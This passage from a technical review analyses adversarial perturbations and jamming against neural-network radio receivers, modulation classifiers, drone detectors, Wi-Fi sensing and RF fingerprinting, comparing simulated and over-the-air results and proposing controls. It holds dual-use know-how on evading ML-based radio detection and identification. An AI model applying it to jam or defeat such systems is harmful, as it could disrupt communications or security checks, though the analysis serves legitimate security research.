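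But Saini and colleagues did not test their perturbations on a conventional receiver, so their results can't show how much of the damage is specific to neural networks. They describe training with varying noise levels but don't mention interference. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) observes that researchers typically evaluate neural receivers under the same conditions they were trained in, which would make a weakness to interference easy to miss.

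The match is also limited to where the energy lies. An ordinary pilot jammer might send noise, as in *PyJama*, while Saini and colleagues' optimiser chose a separate amplitude and phase for every resource element at each antenna. Energy per resource element, like a power spectrum, contains no information about those phases.

An experiment on a related system shows how much the waveform can matter. In some 5G designs, the phone measures the channel from the base station's pilots, compresses the result with a neural network and sends it to the base station. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated a jammer that transmits only during the pilot symbol. They compared an optimised signal with random symbols beamed at the phone. The received energy differed by only about 0.10 dB on average, but the optimised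 signal caused a 5.3 dB larger error in the base station's reconstruction of the channel. Since both signals hit the pilots with nearly equal strength, the waveform probably caused most of the difference.

### The missing channel

Saini and colleagues add the perturbation directly at the receiving antennas and leave out the channel between the jammer and the receiver, so they don't claim a realisable attack. They mention adding a physical adversary channel as a possible extension.

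Zhai and colleagues' results suggest how much this omission could matter. They did include the attacker's channel, and gave the attacker 32 antennas and a PSR of −4 dB. Without an attack, the error in the reconstructed channel was about 8% of the channel's own power. An attacker with a strong line of sight to the phone raised the error to about 120%, knowing only the statistics of its own channel. Without a line of sight, an attacker with the same kind of knowledge raised it to only 14%. One that knew its channel exactly still reached 134% without a line of sight, but that knowledge would be hard to obtain in practice.

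Defences that rely on the jammer's channel can also fail. Against the *PyJama* receiver that estimates this channel during silent symbols, the optimiser learned not to jam during those symbols, so the receiver had nothing to estimate. Ulbricht and colleagues also simulated a single-antenna jammer that breaks the OFDM format by leaving out the copied section at the start of each symbol. Its interference spread over all 16 dimensions available to a 16-antenna receiver, so cancelling a single direction no longer removed it.

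Saini and colleagues' perturbation concentrates on the pilots, and this is the feature most likely to survive a real channel. Echoes and unknown phases scramble a waveform, but power sent during a pilot symbol still arrives mostly during that symbol if the jammer's timing is accurate to a fraction of the symbol's 36 microseconds. To achieve that timing, the jammer must synchronise with the link and know its format. For that reason, *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (2026) describes wideband noise as a far more likely attack on 5G, and it tests only wideband noise.

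## Perturbations sent between software-defined radios

The simulated attack on 5G receivers left out the channel between the jammer and the receiver, as most attacks on modulation classifiers do. Other researchers have tested whether a perturbation still works after passing through a channel, first with simulated channels and later with software-defined radios, which can transmit almost any waveform an experimenter computes.

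### Three positions for an attacker

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, sort attacks by where the perturbation joins the signal:

- With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation to the classifier's input, inside the receiver. No channel affects it, but the attacker must already have broken into the receiver's signal processing.
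- In a "self protect" attack, the transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. The perturbation stays synchronised with the signal, but noise and the eavesdropper's errors in tuning and timing affect both.
- In a "cover" attack, a separate device sends the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the eavesdropper's antenna. The two are not synchronised.

A hostile jammer is in the same physical position as a cover device. Flowers and colleagues simulated only the direct-access and self-protect attacks.

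With direct access, a fast-gradient perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB made the classifier less accurate than random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same. Small receiver errors weakened the attack. Flowers and colleagues computed the perturbation for consecutive blocks of 128 samples, but an eavesdropper doesn't know where those blocks begin. At a PSR of −12 dB, starting each block four samples late raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. The perturbation was still aligned with the signal, so the attack weakened only because the window moved.

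A tuning error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10%. Over 128 samples, that error rotates the phase by 46°. The classifier had been trained with errors ten times as large and still classified clean signals well. The perturbation apparently depended on phase details that the classifier had learned to ignore in clean signals.

Noise also reduced the attack's success for three of the four modulations tested. The classifier misclassified BPSK signals with a −8 dB perturbation nearly every time at high SNR, but recognised them 20% of the time at an SNR of 10 dB.

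### What a simulated channel does

Kim and colleagues simulated a separate channel for the attacker's signal, with fading and loss over distance. At an SNR of 10 dB, a weak perturbation designed without accounting for this channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. They then compared ways to account for the channel when designing the perturbation.

Suppose the channel multiplies sample j of the perturbation by hⱼ, and the attacker wants the waveform g to arrive. The obvious solution is to divide by the channel in advance:

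δⱼ ∝ gⱼ / hⱼ

The perturbation then arrives with the right shape. However, the division spends most of the power on samples where the channel is weakest, so little of it reaches the receiver. Their more effective method multiplies by the complex conjugate of the channel instead:

δⱼ ∝ hⱼ* gⱼ

This corrects the phase and puts more power where the channel is strong. If g is the gradient, the same choice is also optimal for a locally linear network, because it maximises the sum of hⱼδⱼgⱼ* for a given transmitted power.

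A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel failed at a receiver with a different one. To fool several receivers at once, the attacker had to include all their channels in the design. An earlier version of this work, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), also tested whether knowing the channel helps an attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation computed from 40 recorded signals and the exact channel beat the other limited-information attacks. At high power, it even beat the division method, which used both the exact channel and the exact signal. All of these tests were simulations, despite the words "over-the-air" in the title.

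The simulated channel may have distorted a waveform's shape more than a real indoor channel would. Its equations give each of the 128 samples a separate fading coefficient. If those coefficients vary independently, they change each sample of a perturbation differently. At a sampling rate of 10 MHz, 128 samples last only 12.8 microseconds, and a real indoor channel hardly changes in that time. It would mostly apply the same scaling and phase rotation to all the samples, with some blurring from echoes.

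### Two radios in a room

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues sent perturbations between two software-defined radios at 5 GHz with a 10 MHz bandwidth. In most of the tests, one radio transmitted both the signal and the perturbation, as in a self-protect attack. The classifier assigned each block of 1,024 samples to one of 24 modulations.

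PGD was too slow for a radio that sends millions of samples per second, so Sandler and colleagues used universal perturbations, which they could compute in advance. They tried one pattern for all signals and a set with one pattern per modulation. The set was more effective, and it is easy to use because the modulation is known at the transmitter.

The classifier's accuracy was 5.4% lower on clean signals and 3.7% lower on perturbed ones in a test at 4 feet (1.2 metres) than in simulation. If transmission had destroyed the perturbation, accuracy on the perturbed signals would have risen. Sandler and colleagues think both drops occurred because the classifier had trained only on simulated signals. Increasing the distance to 16 feet (4.9 metres), with or without a direct line of sight, changed accuracy by less than 1%, although the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB.

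Increasing the distance was a less demanding test than it sounds. The signal and perturbation left the same antenna, so both weakened by 11.8 dB and the PSR stayed the same. Quadrupling the distance in empty space weakens a signal by 12 dB, so the room seems to have added little to the loss. Echoes were probably mild too. If the radios sampled at 10 MHz, each sample lasted 100 nanoseconds, in which radio waves travel 30 metres. Most echoes in a small room would arrive within a fraction of a sample, so the channel would be close to a single scaling and rotation.

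A cable also joined the two radios' clocks, which removed any frequency offset between them. Without the cable, a clock mismatch of two parts per million would shift a 5 GHz carrier by 10 kHz. That shift is 0.1% of a 10 MHz sampling rate, the same offset that weakened the attack in Flowers and colleagues' simulation, and it rotates the phase through a full circle over 1,024 samples.

### Why the design needed random phases

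The phase rotation was still unknown, and Sandler and colleagues found that allowing for it was crucial. When computing a universal perturbation, they rotated each training signal by a random angle so that the perturbation would work at any phase. They had also trained the classifier with random rotations, which was particularly important for recognising transmitted signals at all.

If a classifier gives the same answer however much its input is rotated in phase, its gradient rotates with the signal. On a locally linear network, a fixed pattern would then push the classifier toward the correct answer at half of all phase angles. A phase-independent pattern that works at nearly every angle must therefore rely on effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

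The pattern may contain features of a different modulation, which the classifier recognises at any phase. Sandler and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they tried to make the classifier choose particular wrong answers, universal perturbations mostly pushed it towards a few classes, especially one form of analogue amplitude modulation (AM-DSB-SC). The pattern might therefore act somewhat like a second, weaker transmission of that type. A simple test would be to transmit a real AM signal of equal power. If it harmed classification to a similar degree, this kind of perturbation would have a counterpart in ordinary interference.

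Universal perturbations were also more fragile than PGD perturbations. In simulation, Sandler and colleagues added Gaussian noise after the perturbation. With enough noise, accuracy under a universal perturbation was the same as with the noise alone. PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

### What the shuffled copy controls for

Sandler and colleagues transmitted both matched-power controls, Gaussian noise and a shuffled copy of the perturbation. Neither reduced accuracy much, but the original perturbation did. The shuffled copy still contained any unusually large samples, so those alone can't have caused the drop in accuracy, and the order of the samples must matter.

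But the order of the samples also determines the spectrum. A pure tone, for instance, has all its power at one frequency because its samples repeat in a regular cycle. Shuffling them makes the spectrum look like that of white noise. Randomly shuffling any pattern gives every frequency equal power on average, except zero frequency, where the power stays the same.

The signals in Sandler and colleagues' second dataset have four samples per symbol, so they occupy between a quarter and half of the sampled band, depending on the transmitter's filter. Shuffling a perturbation that lies inside the signal's band moves at least half of its power out of that band. Modulation classifiers seem most sensitive to perturbations inside the signal's band, so the shuffled copy might do less harm for that reason alone. Shuffling might also make an ordinary narrowband interferer less harmful.

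Two further controls would separate the effect of the spectrum from that of the exact waveform.

| What replaces the perturbation | Distribution of sample values | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Different | Flat |
| Shuffled copy | Same | Nearly flat |
| Noise filtered to the perturbation's spectrum | Different | Same |
| Delayed copy, with the end wrapped to the start | Same | Same |

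All four controls have the same power as the perturbation. If filtered noise did as much harm as the original, an interferer would only need to transmit at the right frequencies. If only the delayed copy did as much harm, the effect would depend on the detailed waveform but not on its timing. Sandler and colleagues used only the first two controls, so their results rule out power and sample values as the explanation but don't show how much of the effect comes from the spectrum.

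### The cost in bit errors

A transmitter that hides its modulation must still get its message through, so Sandler and colleagues measured bit errors in signals carrying known bits, with the perturbation fixed at 14 dB below the signal. Over the air, the perturbation raised the bit error rate by less than 1% compared with Gaussian noise of the same power. The difference was also small in simulation, though larger at high SNR. They suggest that the repeating pattern may create beat frequencies, or that what confuses the classifier also makes decoding slightly harder.

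The same waveform can therefore affect a conventional demodulator almost as noise would, but affect a neural classifier very differently from noise. Whether a perturbation acts like interference depends on the receiver as well as the waveform.

Sandler and colleagues' demodulator found the signal's timing and phase by comparing the received samples with the complete transmitted signal. An ordinary receiver knows only the preamble and pilots, so the absolute error rates may be too low. The comparison between perturbations and noise is still fair because both went through the same demodulator.

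Flowers and colleagues simulated stronger perturbations, which disrupted communication with the intended receiver more. At a PSR of −8 dB, a BPSK transmitter needed about 2 dB more SNR to keep its original error rate. QPSK needed about 4 dB more to bring the classifier's accuracy below 20%. For 16-QAM, a perturbation at −4 dB caused errors in about 16% of bits even without noise. In many conditions, an attack that strong would harm the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

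### Moving the perturbation to another transmitter

Sandler and colleagues also tested a version of the cover attack that they call smart jamming. One radio repeatedly sent the universal perturbation. Because they had only two radios, the other both sent and received the ordinary signals, using separate antennas. Random delays kept the perturbation unsynchronised with the signals. The attack was only moderately less effective than when one device sent both the perturbation and the signals.

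This test is better evidence that the attack is realisable than the single-transmitter test, because the perturbation reached the receiver through its own channel, at an unknown phase and time. Using random phases in the design was good preparation for that. But the signal's transmitter and receiver were parts of the same radio, so they shared a clock and the signal had no frequency offset. If the cable still linked that clock to the jammer's, the perturbation had no frequency offset either. The test also had a direct line of sight and no unrelated traffic.

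### Results that seem to disagree

*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022) reported a much lower success rate on hardware. The network in this study identified five radios by small imperfections in their circuits. An eavesdropper recorded the radios' transmissions, and five other radios replayed the recordings. The network attributed a replay to the radio it imitated only 30% of the time. Restuccia and colleagues concluded that the channel inevitably makes such attacks less effective.

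The 30% figure is weak evidence about computed perturbations, because the replays contained none. The network identified the genuine devices only 59% of the time, and impostors sending their own unmodified waveforms succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among five devices. From that 20% baseline, the replays closed about a quarter of the gap to 59%. The channel may not be the only reason they fell short, because the recorder and the replaying radio both add imperfections of their own, and the network was trained to detect such imperfections.

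On the same testbed, Restuccia and colleagues trained a filter to modify the attacker's signal, using the network's outputs as feedback. The network matched the filtered signals to the target devices 97% of the time, much more reliably than it recognised the devices themselves. The filtered signals probably exploit features that genuine transmissions contain only weakly, since good imitation alone can't explain the higher rate. The recordings were closer to real transmissions but fooled the network far less often.

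Restuccia and colleagues' simulated jamming of a modulation classifier is easier to compare with Sandler and colleagues' work. They optimised the jamming waveform over many inputs and did not assume that it was synchronised with the signal. Without fading, the jammer reduced accuracy from 60% to about 20%. Fading weakened the attack considerably, but a strong jamming signal still cut accuracy roughly in half.

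In a 2020 review, Wong and colleagues judged attacks borrowed from other fields, such as image recognition, to be of limited concern for deployed radio systems. They argued that to overcome the channel, an attacker has to raise the perturbation's power until it seriously interferes with communication. The bit error rates that Flowers and colleagues measured for 16-QAM fit this argument. Flowers also co-wrote the review.

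The argument applies to attackers who want a message to get through. A hostile jammer has no message to protect, although a stronger signal still uses more power and is easier to notice. Wong and colleagues also expected more sophisticated attacks that account for the channel, the error-correcting code or the device. Sandler and colleagues' patterns are a modest example, because allowing for random phase was enough to make a perturbation 14 dB below the signal work across a room.

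The results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Kim and colleagues' weak attacks failed when they didn't account for a channel that altered each sample separately, and Flowers and colleagues' attacks weakened when the window or frequency shifted. Sandler and colleagues designed for an unknown phase, worked in a room where the channel probably changed mainly the phase, and used a cable to remove the frequency offset. Their success shows that a perturbation can survive transmission, but not that the same pattern would work with independent clocks or strong echoes.

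### Drones, other traffic and independent transmitters

Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) relaxed some of these conditions in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, where they attacked networks that find drones by their radio signals. The receiver turns 100 MHz of spectrum around 2.45 GHz into a spectrogram, and an object detector of the kind used on photographs draws a box around each transmission and names the drone. The attacker wants the detector to miss one type of drone while still finding the others.

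Gazit and colleagues computed a waveform of 65,536 IQ samples, lasting about half a millisecond, and a separate transmitter repeated it continuously. They shifted the waveform by random amounts while designing it, so it needed no synchronisation. In software, they limited it to a PSR of −10 dB. They designed the version for the radio tests on five detectors of their own, which had the same architectures as the targets but were trained on different data.

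The target drone was 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiving antenna, and three other drones transmitted on channels they selected automatically. The perturbation raised the share of the target's signals that the five detectors missed from between 0.2% and 9.6% to between 71.5% and 100%. In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, the detectors missed at least 99%. They still found most signals from the other drones, missing at most 18.3% with the perturbation and at most 14.7% without it.

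This test included an independent transmitter and real traffic from other devices, and the attack worked on detectors that the attacker didn't have. But spectrograms make the attacker's task easier than raw IQ samples do. Each column covers 1,024 samples and keeps the strength at each frequency but not the phase. The frequency bins are 120 kHz wide, so a frequency error of two parts per million at 2.45 GHz, or 4.9 kHz, hardly moves the pattern. The perturbation's phase relative to a drone's signal matters only where the two overlap in time and frequency.

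The spectrogram also shows power in decibels, so a perturbation well below the drone's power could stand out clearly from the background in the gaps between the drone's transmissions. It might then work by visibly changing the spectrogram around the signal instead of subtly altering the signal itself.

Noise would be a useful control for this, but Gazit and colleagues reported using it only in software, where Gaussian noise left the detectors' average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed signals and false alarms) at 0.90 or higher. The perturbation they later transmitted reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.54. The attack seems to have been stronger over the air than in software, which is unexpected. This may be partly because the radio tests counted any detection with a confidence below 0.4 as a miss. The transmitted perturbation could also have been stronger than intended,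 although they adjusted its power to match the software tests. Sending equally strong noise and a shuffled copy of the perturbation from the same transmitter would show how much of the effect came from the waveform.

Other recent work fills only some of the gaps. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026), a real-time attack on Wi-Fi sensing followed a similar trend to offline processing as the attack's power changed. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues used signals from real devices but added the perturbations in software.

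Neither Sandler and colleagues nor Gazit and colleagues tested moving transmitters. Gazit and colleagues' drones were switched on but idle, at fixed distances in an office, and the target stayed on one channel. Motion changes the fading and the received power but shifts the frequency only slightly. A car approaching at 30 metres per second shifts a 5 GHz signal by about 500 Hz, which turns the phase by 18° over the 1,024 samples that Sandler and colleagues' classifier used. A clock mismatch of two parts in a million has twenty times that effect. For attacks on raw IQ samples, repeating Sandler and colleagues' test without the cable could therefore be more informative than moving the transmitter.

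## Wi-Fi sensing and device identification: what physical constraints leave of an attack

Some neural networks infer what people in a room are doing from how Wi-Fi signals reach a receiver, or identify the device that sent a packet from small flaws in its circuits. Most attacks on these networks change the measurements in software, after the receiver has processed the radio signal. Researchers have therefore tried to limit the changes to ones a transmitter could plausibly cause.

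### How Wi-Fi can detect movement

Channel state information (CSI) is the set of estimates of h that a Wi-Fi receiver makes from each packet's preamble. When a person moves, some echoes' paths get longer or shorter. The wavelength at 5 GHz is 6 cm, so an echo whose path grows by 6 cm goes from reinforcing the direct signal to cancelling it and back again. The amplitude of h falls and rises as the path changes, and walking, sitting down and falling each produce a different pattern. A sensing network usually takes the amplitudes from a few hundred packets, arranged in a grid of subcarriers against time, and classifies the activity. Other networks use the same measurements to identify a person by their walk.

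Interference e on a preamble symbol s shifts the estimate just as interference on a 5G pilot does:

ĥ = h + (e + n)/s

where n is noise. An attacker can transmit e, change s at the router, or alter ĥ in the receiver's software.

### An upper bound with conditions

In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) add the perturbation in software, after the CSI has been extracted. They do this because computing the worst radio signal would require gradients through the receiver's synchronisation and its automatic gain control, which adjusts amplification, and neither can be differentiated. They call the resulting disruption a strict upper bound on what an attacker can cause.

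A jammer can only affect the network by changing the measurements, so the worst possible change of a given size is at least as bad as any change of that size a jammer could cause. But this bound applies to the size of the change in the processed data, while a jammer is limited by its transmit power. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes normalise each subcarrier's amplitudes by their mean and spread. Suppose a subcarrier's amplitude varies by 10% of its mean. If the perturbation is added after normalisation, as their description suggests, a PSR of −20 dB corresponds to a change of only 1% of the mean amplitude, or −40 dB relative to the received signal. The bound also holds only if the search finds the worst perturbation, which PGD can't guarantee.

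The experiments covered five networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), two convolutional networks (LeNet and ResNet18), a recurrent network (BiLSTM) and a transformer (TimeSformer). The data came from two collections. NTU-Fi, recorded in a laboratory, has 1,200 samples of six activities and 840 samples of 14 people walking. CSI-Bench, recorded with commercial devices in homes and offices, supplied 22,636 samples of five activities and 11,485 samples of five people.

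The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and five random restarts, at PSRs of −40, −20, −10 and −5 dB. In the constrained version, each perturbation also goes through a series of operations:

- Across subcarriers, a matrix C mixes each value with its neighbours, because a real channel varies gradually with frequency.
- Across time, a Gaussian-weighted moving average removes abrupt changes, because people move slowly compared with the rate of measurement.
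- Across antennas, a matrix computed from clean measurements makes the values at different antennas correlated.
- A small penalty in the loss discourages perturbed data from differing statistically from clean data.

A final step shrinks the perturbation to the power limit. In one version, the entries of C are

C_ij = exp[−(2πτ|f_i − f_j|)²]

where f_i and f_j are subcarrier frequencies and τ is the spread of the echoes' delays. With τ = 50 nanoseconds and subcarriers 312.5 kHz apart, the weight is 0.99 for an adjacent subcarrier, 0.38 for one ten places away and 0.02 for one twenty places away. A perturbation on a single subcarrier therefore spreads over several dozen.

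### Success with and without the constraints

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without and then with the constraints. The first two results columns are averages over all the networks and all four PSRs. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested universal perturbations only at −10 dB, so the figures for those perturbations aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Task and dataset | Attacker has the network | Computed on another network | Universal |
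|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi | 53.5 → 27.1 | 8.8 → 3.5 | 59.1 → 30.3 |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 75.4 → 19.3 | 14.4 → 5.0 | 72.3 → 20.5 |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2 → 7.0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.1 |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2 → 5.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 10.9 → 0.1 |

For activity recognition, the physical constraints reduced the number of successful attacks by between half and three quarters. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between networks. On NTU-Fi activities, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the MLP and 60.6% against TimeSformer.

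When the attacker had access to the neural network, constraints raised the attack's success rate for identification on CSI-Bench from 2.2% to 5.4%. Every constrained perturbation was also available to the unconstrained search, so that search must have missed the worst case. Its 2.2% is therefore not an upper bound on the attack's success rate, at least for this task. Smoothing may have helped the optimiser avoid poor solutions.

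Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is much more resistant than activity recognition, but they attacked the two tasks differently. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if it caused any wrong answer, while an attack on identification had to make the network output a chosen person. After adversarial training on NTU-Fi, identification accuracy was 95.8% on clean data and 99.9% under attack. An attacker can always do nothing, so accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy, and the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

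### Physics or a stand-in for it

The filters across frequency, time and antennas describe how a channel varies when people move. Interference enters the measurement through the term (e + n)/s and needn't vary in the same way. Even the receiver's thermal noise isn't smooth in this way, because it is independent across subcarriers, packets and antennas. The filters would also smear out a tone on a single subcarrier or a burst that hits the preamble of one packet, both of which occur in Wi-Fi reception.

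A separate jammer would find it especially hard to keep its perturbation smooth over time. When e is weak, it changes the measured amplitude by about |e/s|·cos θ, where θ is the angle between e/s and h. If the jammer's clock differs from the router's by two parts in a million at 5 GHz, θ makes ten full rotations per millisecond. Packets are rarely spaced by a whole number of rotations, so the same jamming waveform raises the amplitude in one packet and lowers it in the next. The smoothness constraint would remove such a rough perturbation.

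The constraints also allow perturbations that a simple jammer couldn't produce. The antenna matrix makes some combinations of values more likely, but if it is invertible, as it usually is, every combination remains possible. A jammer with one antenna can't produce every combination, as the 5G case showed. The attack also uses all 250 measurements in a sample at once, so the perturbation of the first packet can depend on a movement that the person hasn't made yet.

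The filters also smooth the perturbation further on every pass, so they are not true projections, which change nothing when applied a second time. A ripple that loses half its amplitude in each pass retains less than a thousandth of it after ten, unless the gradient keeps restoring it. The attack applies the filters at every step, so the constraint in practice depends on the number and size of the steps as well as on the channel.

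The constraints are based on real properties of channels, but Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call them a proxy and say that checking them against real wireless attacks is an important next step. That caution fits the evidence better than their conclusion that unconstrained attacks "drastically overestimate" real-world vulnerability.

### A constraint derived from the signal path

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* starts from what a transmitter can control. Its attack, GRAW, runs on a router that tries to stop another device from monitoring people's movements. The router changes a preamble symbol from x to x + b. Because b passes through the same channel as x, the estimates at the receiving antennas change by

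a = h·b/x

where h and a have one entry per receive antenna. The router can choose b freely for each subcarrier. It can therefore target individual subcarriers, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe as impossibly precise. What it can't do is choose the change at each antenna separately. When the attack algorithm asks for a combination a that no b can produce, GRAW uses the closest one available:

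b = x(h·a)/‖h‖²

This is a true projection, and it comes directly from the equation for the received signal.

Fawzi and colleagues' dimension count implies that using one value for all three antennas, instead of a separate value for each, should require √3 times the amplitude, or 4.8 dB more. In tests on recorded data, GRAW needed less than 1.9 dB more than a hypothetical router that could send a separate preamble to each antenna. GRAW computes each perturbation from the five most recent measurements, without using future ones, through a network trained to imitate perturbations computed from complete recordings.

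Compared with attacks that altered the measurements in software, GRAW needed at most 1.6 dB more to remove half of the classifier's accuracy and 1.9 dB more to remove 80% of it. In a live test between software-defined radios, it removed over half of the accuracy at a PSR of −4 dB, while 99.7% of packets still got through. (This PSR is based on average amplitudes, and covers only the preamble.)

GRAW's penalty of less than 2 dB is not directly comparable with the large drop that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found. The software attacks in the GRAW tests computed perturbations on a substitute network and relied mainly on a single gradient step, so they were weaker than a 100-step attack on the target itself. GRAW's router also shares its clock and channel with the preamble, which removes the phase problem that a separate jammer faces. The small penalty is therefore evidence of what a compromised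 or privacy-protecting router can do, but little evidence of what a separate jammer can do.

The fall from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench measures how much one search algorithm relied on rough patterns when the perturbation's power in the processed data was fixed. It isn't the share of attacks that would survive transmission, because the filters remove some perturbations that a router could send and keep some that a jammer couldn't. It also doesn't show how much extra power would restore the lost success, which the GRAW tests measured. Part of the fall may reflect a harder search, and a longer or better search might recover some of the lost success. For BiLSTM on CSI-Bench activities, the constraints increased the computing time per sample from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds and cut success from 98.4% to 30.3%.

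### A detector that expects noise to have no structure

In 2026, *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues presented NoiFi, which uses structure to detect attacks on Wi-Fi sensing, on the same principle as a shuffled control. NoiFi estimates the clean signal with a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from CSI, then removes that estimate to leave a residual. It makes five shuffled copies of the residual and passes the residual and the copies through most of the sensing network, which turns each into 512 numbers. If the residual's numbers are far from those of its shuffled copies, its structure affects what the network computes, and NoiFi reports an attack.

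Shahriar and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on data from seven human activities and eight movements of a robotic arm, adding all perturbations in software without physical constraints. With access to the network, PGD succeeded every time on both datasets. The fast gradient method succeeded on 72% of the human samples and 87% of the robot samples, and universal perturbations succeeded on 72% and 85%.

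These perturbations may have been large. For human activities, Shahriar and colleagues give the length of the PGD perturbation as about 127. If this is the length for a single input, which has 45,000 values, the average change per value is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would overwhelm the signal. If it covers all 100 test perturbations together, the average is a more plausible 0.06.

NoiFi's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, was between 0.96 and 1.00 for human activities and 1.00 for the robotic arm when the attacker had the network. With the threshold set to keep false alarms below 1%, however, NoiFi caught only 45% of fast-gradient attacks on human activities. It withstood an adaptive attacker who tried to fool the classifier and lower NoiFi's score at the same time. The more weight this attacker gave to the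 score, the less often the attacks succeeded, and NoiFi still detected nearly all the successful ones.

The harmless inputs in the main test were shuffled adversarial perturbations. NoiFi easily accepts these because shuffling them again produces similar noise. Shahriar and colleagues also tested synthetic noise with some structure. Against an iterative attack similar to PGD, AUROC was 0.986 with isolated spikes as the harmless noise and 0.979 with small patches. These results are good, but a tone, a neighbour's packet or an unfamiliar movement has much more structure than a few patches, and shuffling would destroy that structure.

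The two studies make nearly opposite assumptions about realistic disturbances. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes require them to be smooth, like changes in a channel, while Shahriar and colleagues mostly model harmless ones as unstructured, like thermal noise. Both kinds occur at real receivers. Smooth perturbations would be a hard test for NoiFi, especially for a version that replaces the noise-removing network with a filter and examines only the highest 2% of frequencies, where a smooth perturbation has little energy. Smooth but harmless disturbances would test whether NoiFi raises false alarms.

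### Recognising a transmitter by its flaws

No two transmitters are exactly alike, even two of the same model. The circuits for I and Q may amplify by slightly different amounts, the carrier may be slightly off frequency, and the power amplifier may compress strong signals a little. These flaws don't prevent communication, but they leave a radio fingerprint that a neural network can learn. A receiver could use this fingerprint to check the identity of cheap devices that lack strong cryptography.

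Ma and colleagues used a software-defined radio to record 20 transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors. Ten were of two types, and the other ten were all the same model. The radio was two metres away, in line of sight. The classifiers' input was a spectrogram of the packet's preamble, processed to reduce the effect of the channel.

A PGD perturbation at −30 dB reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while Gaussian noise of the same power had almost no effect. The success rate of universal perturbations levelled off at about 90%, because a strong pattern made the network attribute every packet to the same device, which is correct for a tenth of packets when there are ten devices.

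Ma and colleagues added the perturbations in software, directly to the spectrogram, and no transmitter can do that, because the spectrogram of two overlapping signals isn't the sum of their spectrograms. If a perturbation has amplitude r relative to the signal in some cell, the combined power there is

1 + 2r·cos θ + r²

where θ is the phase between them. At −30 dB, r² is 0.001 but 2r is 0.063. The effect on the spectrogram therefore depends mostly on a phase that the attacker would have to control. Power limits in the spectrogram also don't translate directly into power at the antenna.

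Within these limits, the universal patterns still worked months later and when they started late. A pattern made from recordings that began in August 2022 worked about as well on five days between late December and early January, with a success rate of around 84% on the convolutional network at −16 dB. In another test, Ma and colleagues let the attacker use the first two of the preamble's eight chirps to synchronise, then added a delay of up to a millisecond. Each chirp lasts about one millisecond, so the perturbation covered between five and six of the eight. With this late start, a pattern from a different network and different devices still caused 81.7% of packets to be misclassified at −18 dB, compared with about 0.4% for noise.

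The tests show that the fingerprints and the classifier's weaknesses lasted for months. Because the transmitters and the receiver stayed in place, the tests don't show that the attack would still work in a new room or with a moving device, where the channel would be different.

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) did vary the channel when attacking a system that recognises Iridium communication satellites. The system reduces the start of each message to a fingerprint and rejects the message if the fingerprint is too far from a stored example. The researchers optimised one jamming signal over up to 100 messages, filtered it to a realistic bandwidth at each step and gave it random phases. They tested it offline on real satellite recordings, using a hardware channel emulator instead of transmitting it over the air.

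The system rejected half of the genuine messages when the jamming was 30 to 40 dB weaker than the satellite signal. In earlier work, Gaussian jamming had to be much stronger, only about 3 dB below the signal. The results were similar over an emulated rural channel with a clear view, an emulated dense urban channel without one, and a cable. This is probably because, as in Sandler and colleagues' room, the echoes are short compared with the microsecond or more over which the filtered signal changes, and the design allows for any phase. Smailes and colleagues also set the jamming power relative to the satellite signal, so losses on the way to the receiver didn't weaken the attack.

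Some of the optimised signals were bursts at the transitions between symbols, some looked like QPSK transmissions, and some traced swirls like those of a jamming tone. Smailes and colleagues note that these three forms are surprisingly similar to known methods of jamming the satellite's decoder. A fourth form, with very sharp bursts along the I and Q axes, appeared only when the attacker could match the satellite's phase. A receiver's filters might remove it.

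The waveforms resemble jamming even though the optimiser was not set up to imitate a jammer. The resemblance is visual, though, and the fine detail of the waveforms may cause most of the damage. Sending an ordinary tone, a random QPSK signal and plain bursts through the same emulator at −35 dB would show whether the familiar shapes are harmful on their own.

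## Telling a perturbation from noise or interference

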